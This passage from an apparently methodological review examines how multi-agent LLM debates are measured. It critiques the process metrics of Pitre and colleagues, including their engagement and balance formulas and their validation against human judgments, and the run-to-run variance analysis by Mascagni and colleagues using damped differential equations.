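Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, instead calculate scores from the record of an ordinary debate. Each agent states its stance on a scale from −2 to +2 in every round, and a language model rates the quality of its reasoning from 0 to 1. Four measures describe the process:

- Engagement is the average size of an agent's stance changes, weighted by the quality of its reasoning.
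- Responsiveness measures how often agents move closer to the previous average of their peers, again taking quality into account.
- Influence asymmetry measures whether agents move towards one peer much more than towards the others.
- Balance is lower when agents converge suddenly or when the spread of their stances keeps rising and falling.

If $x_{a,t}$ is agent $a$'s stance in round $t$, and $q_{a,t}$ is the quality of its reasoning, engagement for $A$ agents over $T$ rounds is

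$$\text{Engagement}=\frac{1}{A(T-1)}\sum_{a=1}^{A}\sum_{t=2}^{T}q_{a,t}\,|x_{a,t}-x_{a,t-1}|.$$

An agent that considers every objection and keeps its stance for good reasons therefore scores zero. Balance can also mislead:

$$\text{Balance}=\left(1-\frac{C_{\max}}{C_{\text{total}}+\varepsilon}\right)\left(1-\frac{V}{T-2}\right).$$

Here $C_{\max}$ is the largest fall in the spread of stances in one round, $C_{\text{total}}$ is the fall over the whole debate, $V$ counts how often the spread changes direction, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the spread never changes, the formula gives a perfect score of 1, whether the agents agree from the start or disagree throughout.

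Pitre and colleagues checked the measures by telling agents to debate badly. Engagement fell by 81% when agents refused to change position, and responsiveness fell by 79% when they ignored each other. The measures therefore detect these faults, though the drop in engagement follows almost directly from how engagement is defined.

They also compared the measures with human judgments on 60 pairs of debates about city planning and 60 about politics. Combined, the four measures predicted which debate people preferred 70% to 75% of the time. Whether the agents reached consensus predicted it 51% to 57% of the time. But the annotators had instructions to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, so some agreement with measures of those qualities was to be expected.

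On 100 exam questions, the measures also correlated with correct answers (0.52 to 0.57). When the first majority answer was wrong, debates with high process scores reached the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for debates with low scores. Part of this gap may come from the scoring method, because agents usually have to change their answers to correct a wrong majority, and changing answers raises the engagement score.

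The study did not run agents without peers as a control. An unstable agent that moved towards its peers by chance would count as responsive, so the measures describe how positions moved but not whether the peers caused the movement.

#### Repeating the same debate

Mascagni, Agosta and colleagues studied how much debates vary when they start the same way (*Modeling Multi-Agent LLM Debates Through Damped Ordinary Differential Equations*). They used four small Llama and Gemma models and deliberately neutral choices, such as left hand or right hand. Each debate lasted 40 rounds, and they typically ran each set-up 50 times.

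They represent a debate as a point whose position depends on the share of replies so far that support each option. With three options, the point lies inside a triangle, with one option at each corner. The variation between runs at turn $t$ is

$$\eta(t)=\sqrt{S[X(t)]^2+S[Y(t)]^2},$$

where $S[X(t)]$ and $S[Y(t)]$ are the standard deviations of the point's two coordinates across the runs. When two agents started with opposite choices, the variation fell from 0.418 at turn 2 to 0.158 at the end for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 0.352 to 0.249 for the 1-billion-parameter version.

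These falls could occur even if the debates didn't settle down, because each point is an average of all the replies so far, and averages vary less as they include more replies. If every reply were an independent random choice, the variation would shrink by a factor of about 4.5 between turn 2 and turn 40. For the two Llama models it shrank by factors of only 2.6 and 1.4, so some runs probably stayed on different paths.

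Low variation between runs doesn't mean that the agents agree. If two agents always defended opposite options, every run would have the same midpoint and there would be no variation. Mascagni and colleagues fitted equations that follow the curves closely, but they say the equations only summarize the curves and don't explain what causes the variation. To learn whether repeated debates lead to the same positions, a researcher would need to compare each agent's option and reasons across runs.
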